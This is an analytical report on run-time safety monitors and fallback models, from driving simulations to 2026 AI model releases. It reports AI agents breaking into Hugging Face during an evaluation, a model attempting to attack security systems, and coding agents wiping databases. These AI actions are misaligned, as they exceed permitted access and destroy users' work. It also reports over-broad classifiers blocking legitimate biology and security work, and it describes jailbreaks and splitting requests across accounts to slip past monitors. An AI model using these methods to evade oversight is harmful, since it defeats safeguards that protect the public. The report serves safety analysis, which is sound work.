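The monitor made every controller safer, but at every level of traffic it prevented a much smaller share of C5's crashes than of C2's. C5 was the safest controller without the monitor, but it crashed more often than C2 when both had it. The difference was largest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 when neither had the monitor and 18 per cent more often when both did. In default traffic, C5 crashed only 4 per cent more often than C2 when both had the monitor, which could be chance.

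Terrosi and colleagues explain that C5 had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, so a larger share of the remaining situations were too hard for the monitor. A developer who had measured coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same with C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic, but the actual figure was 0.174.

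Without the monitor, these cars crashed every one to three kilometres, and the team do not expect their numbers to carry over to real vehicles. They present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as evidence of how common it is. The experiment also left out any harm from false alarms. The monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the time steps in which the car was safe, which at ten steps a second is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. On a real road, some of these would cause rear-end collisions.

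The same thing can happen at more realistic rates. Suppose an update halves the delivery vehicle's dangerous situations from 1 per 10,000 km to 1 per 20,000 km, while coverage drops from 99 to 95 per cent. Over a million kilometres, dangerous situations fall from 100 to 50, but accidents rise from 1 to 2.5. The developer could miss this increase because the network is twice as good and the coverage still looks respectable.

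This could not happen if the update had only removed dangerous situations. The old version had one accident per million kilometres that the monitor and fallback failed to prevent, and removing situations could not raise that rate. The new network must be creating new dangerous situations that the monitor or fallback handles badly. Popov and Strigini reach the same conclusion more generally. Improving a component is guaranteed to help only if it corrects some failures without making the component fail where it used to succeed, and retraining a network does not ensure this.

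### What to retest after an update

After each update, the developer has to measure D again, and then measure misses and fallback failures in the situations that the new primary gets into. Replaying dangerous situations recorded with the old primary can show that the monitor's software still works, but it can't reveal new dangerous situations. The developer also has to count false alarms again. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard. Measurements of the brakes, the computer's delays and the sensors remain valid as long as the new primary does not drive faster or in conditions that the earlier tests left out.

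This is compatible with the guarantees said to hold for any primary, such as the bound that Wan and colleagues proved, because that bound limits harm in the worst case, while coverage is an average over the situations that one particular primary produces. Suppose engineers had proved that the delivery vehicle has at most one collision per 100,000 km whatever the network does. An update that raised the rate from one per million km to one per 400,000 km would make the vehicle 2.5 times as dangerous but still satisfy the bound. The developer would need to retest for that hazard if the regulator had relied on the lower estimate, but not if the regulator had accepted the bound as safe enough.

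The monitor in the driving simulations had no such ceiling. It failed to prevent between a quarter and nearly half of the crashes, and it would not have protected a primary that got into only those situations. Littlewood and Rushby's result falls between these two cases. A perfect monitor stays perfect whichever primary it is paired with, so P₁ still applies after the primary is updated, but the developer must estimate the new primary's failure rate, F_A.

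### How much testing supports a given rate

Instead of combining separate estimates, a developer can test the whole vehicle and count accidents. If the true accident rate is r per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without an accident is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is 3. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below r, the developer therefore needs to drive about 3/r kilometres without an accident.

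| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Fewer than 1 accident per million km | 3 million km |
| Fewer than 1 accident per 100 million km | 300 million km |
| Fewer than 1 failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

One accident during the test raises the distance required in the third row from 3 million to about 4.7 million kilometres. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing practical for showing failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 demands. They also calculate that 100 aircraft flying for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours, so the test in the last row would take the full working lives of 300 such fleets.

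Measuring coverage on the road takes as much driving as testing the accident rate directly. To show 99 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs about 300 dangerous situations that all end safely. If one occurs every 10,000 km, collecting them takes 3 million kilometres. The developer can reduce the driving only by creating dangerous situations in a simulator or on a test track, and the quality of the result then depends on how closely they resemble the ones the primary will get into in actual use.

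Evidence gathered before a road test can reduce the distance the test has to cover. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. Suppose design reviews and simulations have made an assessor 90 per cent confident that the accident rate is at most one per 10 million km. Under Salako and Muhammad's version of the formula, about 830,000 km without an accident, instead of 3 million km, would then support the claim that the rate is below one per million km. Most of that reduction depends on the 90 per cent prior confidence, which the developer has to justify.

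The calculation also assumes that each kilometre is an independent trial. A vehicle may drive a long way on dry summer roads without an accident and still be dangerous in November. Salako and Muhammad found that if an assessor doubts independence, confidence first rises with failure-free testing and eventually falls again, because a very long run without failures begins to suggest that conditions were unusually favourable.

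Vague failure logs can also make a monitor look better than the evidence warrants. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that fails once after about 900 billion correct checks. An assessor who knows only that it failed needs roughly 10 billion more correct checks to regain 95 per cent confidence, but a cautious assessor who knows whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm may need about 10 trillion.

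All of this testing has to use one version of the software, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. A hundred delivery vehicles that each cover 150 km a day drive 315,000 km in three weeks. If the company retrains its network every three weeks, no version reaches even 830,000 km, let alone 3 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a way to carry evidence over from one version to the next, using what the assessor knows about how the two versions' failure rates are related. The most natural assumption is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The driving simulations show that when a network has a monitor, the developer can't infer that the whole system is at least as safe just because the network has improved.

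## Two language-model releases that relied on a weaker fallback model

Developers of language models have even fewer incidents to count than the makers of a delivery vehicle, because they may never hear of a cyberattack that their model helped with. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that they considered too capable to offer without restrictions. Each company used a monitor that could redirect requests to a weaker model, and each published enough figures to show how much the case for release depended on this fallback.

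### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

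The monitor works in two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts it into categories. *High-risk dual use* covers work such as complex exploitation techniques, which professional security testers and criminals both need. *Harmful actions* include stealing data from other people's computers.

Logged-in users could use the high-risk capabilities by default, and OpenAI rerouted only some flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, an earlier model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users, explains that affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Their accounts therefore stayed on the fallback model until they passed that check. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

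The company measured the monitor's *recall*, the share of dangerous items it flags, and its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct.

| Part of the monitor | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content resembling normal traffic | over 90% | not given |
| Reasoning model, users' prompts | Hard cases | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning model, the model's responses | Hard cases | 88.8% | 24.1% |

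The hard cases included attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and requests on the border between low and high risk, so recall on ordinary traffic is probably better. Even so, the reasoning model missed more than a fifth of the dangerous prompts, and about three in four of the responses it flagged were false alarms.

Checking both the prompt and the response helps less if the two checks tend to miss the same exchanges. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 2.5 per cent of dangerous exchanges (0.222 × 0.112). If the prompt check missed every exchange that the response check missed, the figure would be 11.2 per cent. An attacker looks for requests that get past both checks. The reasoning model is also never applied to an exchange that the topic classifier has not flagged.

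Precision on ordinary traffic could be even lower, because dangerous requests are rare there. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 80 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so its precision is about 7 per cent.

### Why OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent 3,526 hours on the reasoning model in two campaigns. In one, they spent 1,375 hours looking for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past a model's safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests. They made 21 submissions, of which six worked on all six test requests and 14 worked on at least four. In the other, they spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor failed to flag, and experts confirmed 132 of their 279 reports.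 On average, the teams found one jailbreak that worked on all six requests every 229 hours and one confirmed miss every 16 hours.

These averages are weak evidence about skilled attackers. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported no universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts at each request, it succeeded on 77.8 per cent of a set of forbidden requests (the match with the recall figure is a coincidence). With that many retries, the success rate on any single attempt could be below 1 per cent.

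OpenAI still judged that it had sufficiently minimized the risk. It argued that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, that users who found one would still face detection and enforcement, and that the company could quickly fix any that became public. The institute's ten-hour result is evidence against the first claim. It gives some support to the second, because an attacker who needs a hundred attempts for each success will probably have many failed attempts flagged, and OpenAI tracks the risk from each account over time. But the same reasoning model raises the flags that start this deeper review, so a jailbreak that works on the first attempt may not be flagged at all. OpenAI also lists false alarms as a remaining risk because they can delay the detection of real attackers.

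The switch also helps only if GPT-5.2 is less dangerous than GPT-5.3-Codex. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten of the 11 attack scenarios that both models attempted, and GPT-5.2-thinking, the reasoning version of the older model, completed seven. But in tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, GPT-5.2-thinking had a higher average success rate than the newer model on simulated network attacks (100 per cent against 86) and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (80 per cent against 72). The two scored the same at evading detection. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, which may account for some of the difference. Still, for some kinds of attack, a user whose requests go to GPT-5.2 may lose very little capability.

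### Claude Fable 5 and its broad classifiers

Anthropic released one new model under two names on 9 June 2026. A small group of vetted organizations got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which is the same trained network behind additional classifiers. Anthropic's launch announcement said that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry would go to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and that users would receive a notice. The classifiers also screen for *distillation*, the use of Claude's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 adds another topic, the development of frontier language models.

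For cybersecurity, a *probe* monitors the network's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the two outputs to decide whether to block. Like the internal-activity monitor in the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the probe depends on the network it monitors. It is also specific to that network, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each new model.

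In Anthropic's own apps the transfer to Opus 4.8 is automatic, but software that calls the model through the main programming interface gets a refusal unless its developer has turned the fallback on. A refusal withholds a dangerous answer at least as well as a weaker model does, but the fallback makes false alarms less disruptive. If an answer from Opus 4.8 disrupts a legitimate user's work a tenth as much as a refusal would, Anthropic can justify a switch at a tenth of the probability of harm that would justify a refusal.

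Anthropic used this leeway to release Fable 5 sooner. It said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and at first it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers still triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" and expected needless fallbacks to decline.

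### How well the Fable 5 safeguards held in tests

The evidence that the fallback is weaker is much clearer here than for GPT-5.2. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 88.4 per cent of trials on the Firefox browser, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8 per cent. The gap is narrower for finding flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent and Opus 4.8 78.1 per cent on a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description.

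Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers fired consistently throughout its capability tests. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But the 410 attempts covered only 41 flaws, and Fable 5, the stronger model, worked for an average of 27 turns before the classifiers fired. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests when flagged responses were blocked with no fallback. Those runs did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

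Testers who tried to evade the safeguards had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After roughly two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, or around 1,000 hours of effort. It produced no universal jailbreak, but it did produce two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. Participants attacked a substitute, Opus 4.8 behind similar but not identical safeguards, and had fewer tools than a real attacker might. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, used the same substitute and got it to exploit a Firefox vulnerability after spending five days adapting an earlier success to the launch safeguards. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of short tasks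 against Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's interim results are compatible with that for long tasks. For single questions, the safeguards lasted a few hours, so the company's case there depends on a single answer being of little help to an attacker.

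### Withdrawal and return

Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both versions, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one.

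Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8 and several others found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. This is the right comparison for a claim of no uplift, because an attacker gains nothing new from a missed request if the fallback model can already do the work. But the comparison covers only the examples in one report, and a bypass that works on an easy request might also work on a harder one.

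Anthropic addresses that worry with a *safety margin*. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. The margin resembles a switching boundary drawn well inside the set of recoverable states. Engineers can calculate the vehicle's margin in metres, but nobody has a comparable measure of the distance between a debugging question and an attack. Anthropic's judgment that the reported jailbreaks stayed within the margin therefore depends on experts examining what each one produced.

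Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Much like the rule that kept the runway tracker from operating in the afternoon shadow, the new classifier addresses a problem that somebody had already found. The 99 per cent figure doesn't measure how often it blocks techniques that nobody has reported.

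The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion.

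### A narrower classifier and a different fallback

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the rules defining which content to block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could then answer many more everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model. Anthropic estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

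The company verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Its post shows that false alarms fell but gives no recall figure for either version, so readers can't tell from it whether misses rose.

By then the biology fallback was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. A fallback's capability in the relevant field matters more than its overall capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September, reports that Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52.4 per cent of the Firefox trials, about six times the rate for Opus 4.8.

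With Fable 5.1, flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. Anthropic tested the complete system with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and AI research. The exploit figures are a good reason to keep the older model for cyber requests. In June the company had described the fallback as the most recent Opus model. Under that rule, flagged cyber requests would have gone to Opus 5, which is much better at writing exploits and would have been limited only by its own safeguards. A developer who relies on a fallback being weak therefore has to test any newer model on each hazard before switching to it.

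Anthropic also changed what the monitor blocks. It lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where such a search more often precedes an attack. In Anthropic's own coverage test, the new classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples. They still raise more false alarms than Opus 5's classifiers because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

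### What a fallback's weakness can justify

Both companies trusted the fallback because it was too weak to do the harm in question. They argue that if the monitor catches every request for which the new model's extra capability matters, a malicious user gets no more from it than from a model that is already available. This argument covers only added risk, since people can still use Fable 5 to do whatever damage they can do with Opus 4.8.

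It also covers only misuse of the extra capability in the fields the monitor watches. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports some regressions in how the model responds to people discussing suicide and self-harm. The cyber and biology classifiers don't address these regressions, and the company dealt with them largely by changing the standing instructions the model receives in the Claude app. OpenAI had a comparable problem with coding models that destroyed users' work, and trained GPT-5.3-Codex to preserve users' edits. Neither fix involves a fallback, and a safety case would need separate evidence for each.

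A weaker fallback model can also be less *aligned*, which means roughly that it behaves less as its developers intend. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1 with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on, and found minor regressions on several measures of alignment because the fallback was sometimes less aligned than Fable 5.1. Anthropic points out that the fallback is also less able to give serious help to someone planning harm. That makes the trade reasonable for a request about malware, but poor for a harmless request that the monitor flags by mistake, since the user then gets a less aligned model and no safety benefit.

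### The comparison with robotics

An engineer used to run-time assurance for vehicles could fairly object that these systems lack a verified operating region and a verified fallback. The delivery vehicle's proof depends on knowing which states are recoverable, and no one has defined that set for a conversation. A trained classifier sets the boundary instead, and the evidence for the fallback is a series of tests. Under Littlewood and Rushby's formula, such a classifier adds nothing to the reliability that can be claimed for the system. Unlike obstacles on a road, attackers also study the monitor and look for a way past it, so average recall on a test set is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

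The objection rules out any claim that the switch bounds risk in the engineers' sense. But the language-model developers have an easier job in two respects. First, a model can always refuse, and the system can hold back an answer while the monitor decides, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Second, users reach the model only through servers the developer controls, so the developer can place the switch on every route to it.

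The developers mainly reply that the switch is one of several layers of protection. Anthropic calls this "defense in depth" and concedes that no single layer is perfect. It trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, uses classifiers to screen what remains, and has staff later analyse patterns of misuse in traffic kept for 30 days. OpenAI combines its monitor with trained refusals, action against accounts and identity checks.

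The layers' miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently, but attackers search for requests that get through all of them. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, give some idea of how much two of its layers each block. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that the model completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced cyber requests with its standard safeguards, and 2.0 per cent for vetted users, for whom OpenAI removes the system-level guardrails. The model's own refusals therefore accounted for nearly all of the blocking on those requests.

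The refusals were much less reliable under attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 per cent of requests in the company's jailbreak tests. The monitor matters most for the other 41 per cent, so a developer whose safety argument relies on layered safeguards should report the monitor's recall on requests that the model fails to refuse. Recall on a general test set may be much higher, because the set includes requests that the model would have refused anyway.

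The layers that act after an answer has gone out limit how long misuse can continue, which helps more with some hazards than others. A hacking campaign takes many steps, so closing the account after the third may well prevent the harm. Closing the account achieves little if a single answer has already supplied the missing step for a biological weapon. This supports stricter blocking for biology than for hacking, and Anthropic did block almost all biology requests at launch, citing the potentially catastrophic consequences of misuse.

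### False alarms for legitimate users

Fable 5 fell back in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Biologists who used Fable 5 at launch were therefore, in practice, using Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

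In cybersecurity, false alarms can also reduce safety, because defenders have to do much of what attackers do. A team switched to a weaker model may miss a flaw in its own software that an attacker later finds. When the government restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers argued in an open letter, as summarized by The Next Web, that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. The letter was about the ban, but an overcautious classifier also keeps defenders from using the best model, on a smaller scale. A developer who counts only users' annoyance will therefore underestimate the harm of a needless switch.

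Both companies respond by giving vetted users more capability. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only through a programme for vetted security professionals. The model completed 95.0 per cent of the advanced requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. This largely solves the defenders' problem, but the safety case for these users depends much more on identity checks and supervision. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and misalignment.

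### Testing a mixture of two models

Switching between models also makes it hard to tell what a benchmark score measures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 per cent and the model dropped from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score by only 0.22 percentage points, because few of the index's questions triggered the classifiers.

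Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each transfer in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent where Fable 5 worked alone and 17.6 per cent where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8. The difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of the switch, because the diverted tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder or easier.

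Which configuration a developer should test for a release decision depends on the claim being made. To estimate which capabilities a successful jailbreak would expose, the developer has to test the primary model without safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. To predict what users will experience, it has to test the primary model together with the classifiers and fallback actually in service, and repeat the tests whenever it adjusts a classifier. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic, which retains data to help investigate attacks, would have kept a copy of the private questions.

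### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra, a model still in development, partly because of a danger that rerouting users' requests does not address. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that one way a model can reach this level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the delay possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

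OpenAI said such a model could cause severe harm if a malicious user directed it or if it took unauthorized actions by itself. Unauthorized actions can happen during training and testing, before the model has any users. This had just happened with other OpenAI models in July, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later and then paused new training for two weeks. OpenAI has since concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products, which evidently were not protecting the evaluation, would have prevented the incident.

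OpenAI had known about part of this gap since at least February, when it acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its monitoring of models in internal use ran after the fact and could not prevent harm. In August, Astra lacked a development environment secure enough for its capability and sufficiently tested safeguards against both routes to harm. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training. The new monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a response that interrupts risky activity. OpenAI resumed a large training run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place.

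OpenAI also changed the model. In the same jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. To test for unauthorized actions, the company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and gave the models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried.

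OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The fallback for unauthorized actions is to halt the task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor can pause the task and ask the user to review the next action, while elsewhere the task stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. A weaker model would be an odd choice of fallback here, because it would take over a half-finished task from an agent that may already have exceeded its permissions.

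Much of the new evidence therefore concerned the primary model's behavior and the security of its surroundings. The clean result on the break-in test is encouraging, but the test was modelled on a failure that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to correct. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

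## Hazards that a switch cannot cover

When a monitor halts an agent's task, as OpenAI's does for GPT-6 Astra, it prevents only harm that has not happened yet. A switch works only if the monitor can recognize the danger from the information it has, the dangerous action passes through the switch, and the fallback can still prevent the harm. Six kinds of hazard each break at least one of these conditions. A developer facing one of them needs other evidence before release, because a monitor and a fallback that pass all their own tests may still fail to protect against it.

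### Harm complete before anyone can intervene

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes how a coding agent in the software tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that pace, a monitor that stopped the agent after ten seconds would have saved 90 per cent of the files, but it would have saved none if a single command had erased them all at once.

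Once a database is lost with no surviving copy, the system is outside the viability kernel, because no fallback can restore the data. Unlike the classic switch, monitors for language-model agents often check an action only after it happens, because a careful review beforehand would slow the agent down. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. The guide warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. An alert that reports a pause confirms that the system registered a block, but does not confirm that the work stopped.

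Disclosure can be harder to undo than deletion. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup and replace a leaked password, but it cannot take back a patient's medical record once an outsider has read it.

The best remedy is to delay whatever cannot be undone. A file system can keep deleted files hidden for 30 days, and a mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. Where a delay is impractical, a person can approve the action first, as OpenAI advises for consequential actions. These measures give a slow monitor time to work, and in ordinary office software they would probably prevent most of the damage.

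Approval requirements for irreversible actions depend on somebody recognizing which actions are irreversible. A command that is harmless on a test copy can be disastrous on the live database. If engineers require approval for too many commands as a precaution, the approvals lose their value. An agent that issues 1,000 commands in an eight-hour day and needs approval for 1 per cent of them interrupts a person ten times. At 20 per cent, the person gets a request about every two and a half minutes and will probably start approving them unread.

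Recovery from a deletion also depends on having a copy that the agent cannot reach. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air. Before release, a developer needs a list of the irreversible actions the agent can take and a timed drill in which staff restore a realistic system from copies the agent has no permission to touch. Neither helps with disclosed secrets, or with actions that are both urgent and irreversible, such as closing a valve in a chemical plant.

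### Harm that builds up from acceptable steps

Suppose the delivery vehicle turns into a street that is closed for a school fair. It drives slowly and always leaves room to stop, so its monitor allows every command, even though the vehicle should not be there.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this kind of failure in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. They gave a car a mission with required checkpoints, restricted areas and limited fuel, then corrupted its high-level commands so that it would skip a checkpoint, approach or enter a restricted area, or waste too much fuel to finish. The corrupted commands did not necessarily cause a collision. The team compared five monitors with no monitor, using 108 runs for each, with varying traffic and three checkpoint layouts.

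| What the monitor checked | Missions completed | Runs with the mission problem detected | Runs that entered a restricted area | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Driving safety (Simplex switch) | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Driving safety (ORCA, a collision-avoidance method) | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
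| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The percentages are uncertain by up to about nine points either way, so chance could explain the differences in completed missions among the first five rows. The improvement in the last row is too large to be due to chance. The monitors that checked only driving safety never detected a mission problem because they had no information about the mission.

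The monitor that applied the mission rules only to the present state detected a problem in 41 per cent of runs and activated the fallback about 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. By the time the car had broken a rule, it was often too late to complete the mission. Predicting further ahead improved the best monitor's results for the same reason. The car completed 52 to 54 per cent of its missions when that monitor predicted only one or two steps ahead, and 72 to 73 per cent when it predicted four or more. The fallback also took over about a third as often with the longer predictions.

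The team also tested a neural network that other developers had trained to drive on highways, running each set-up 36 times. The network completed 28 per cent of missions alone, 25 per cent with a switch for driving safety, and 75 per cent with the mission monitor.

Tsai and Hariri attribute the remaining failures mainly to the fallback, which could slow down and keep to its lane but could not plan a new route. In all 30 failed missions they analysed, the fallback had taken over but had not prevented the failure. Detection was late or absent in nine of the 30, so the monitor was partly responsible as well. In 24 of the 30, the car also broke the limits for ordinary driving safety. Even when nothing was wrong, the monitor rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of good commands, depending on the look-ahead.

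The experiment shows clearly that a collision monitor can fail to detect that a mission is going wrong. It is much weaker evidence of how well a mission monitor would work on real roads, because the simulator was simple and the researchers both designed the faults and gave the monitor the rules those faults would break. A monitor can check for closed streets, checkpoints and the budget only if someone has specified them beforehand.

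A person can split a dangerous request to a language model into harmless-looking questions in the same way. A monitor can track the total risk over a whole journey or account, as OpenAI does for each account, but this works only if the harm stays within that journey or account. If a company reviews an account after ten suspicious requests, someone who needs to make 60 can spread them over seven accounts and make no more than nine from each. They could also put some of the questions to another company's model.

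Tests can support a release only if they run for the full length of a real task and measure the outcome at the end. Some should use sequences that skilled testers have built so that every step passes the monitor. Harm that spans several accounts or companies remains uncovered, as does harm from any running total that nobody thought to limit.

### Harm that no rule describes

A monitor that adds up steps still needs a limit to compare the total with, and for some harms nobody can write a limit that applies to a single output. Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays misses disease more often in one group of patients than in others. Each missed case produces the same output as a healthy patient, "no disease found", so a monitor that checks one output at a time may have nothing to flag.

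Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured a harm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients whose score was just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The software predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The team estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

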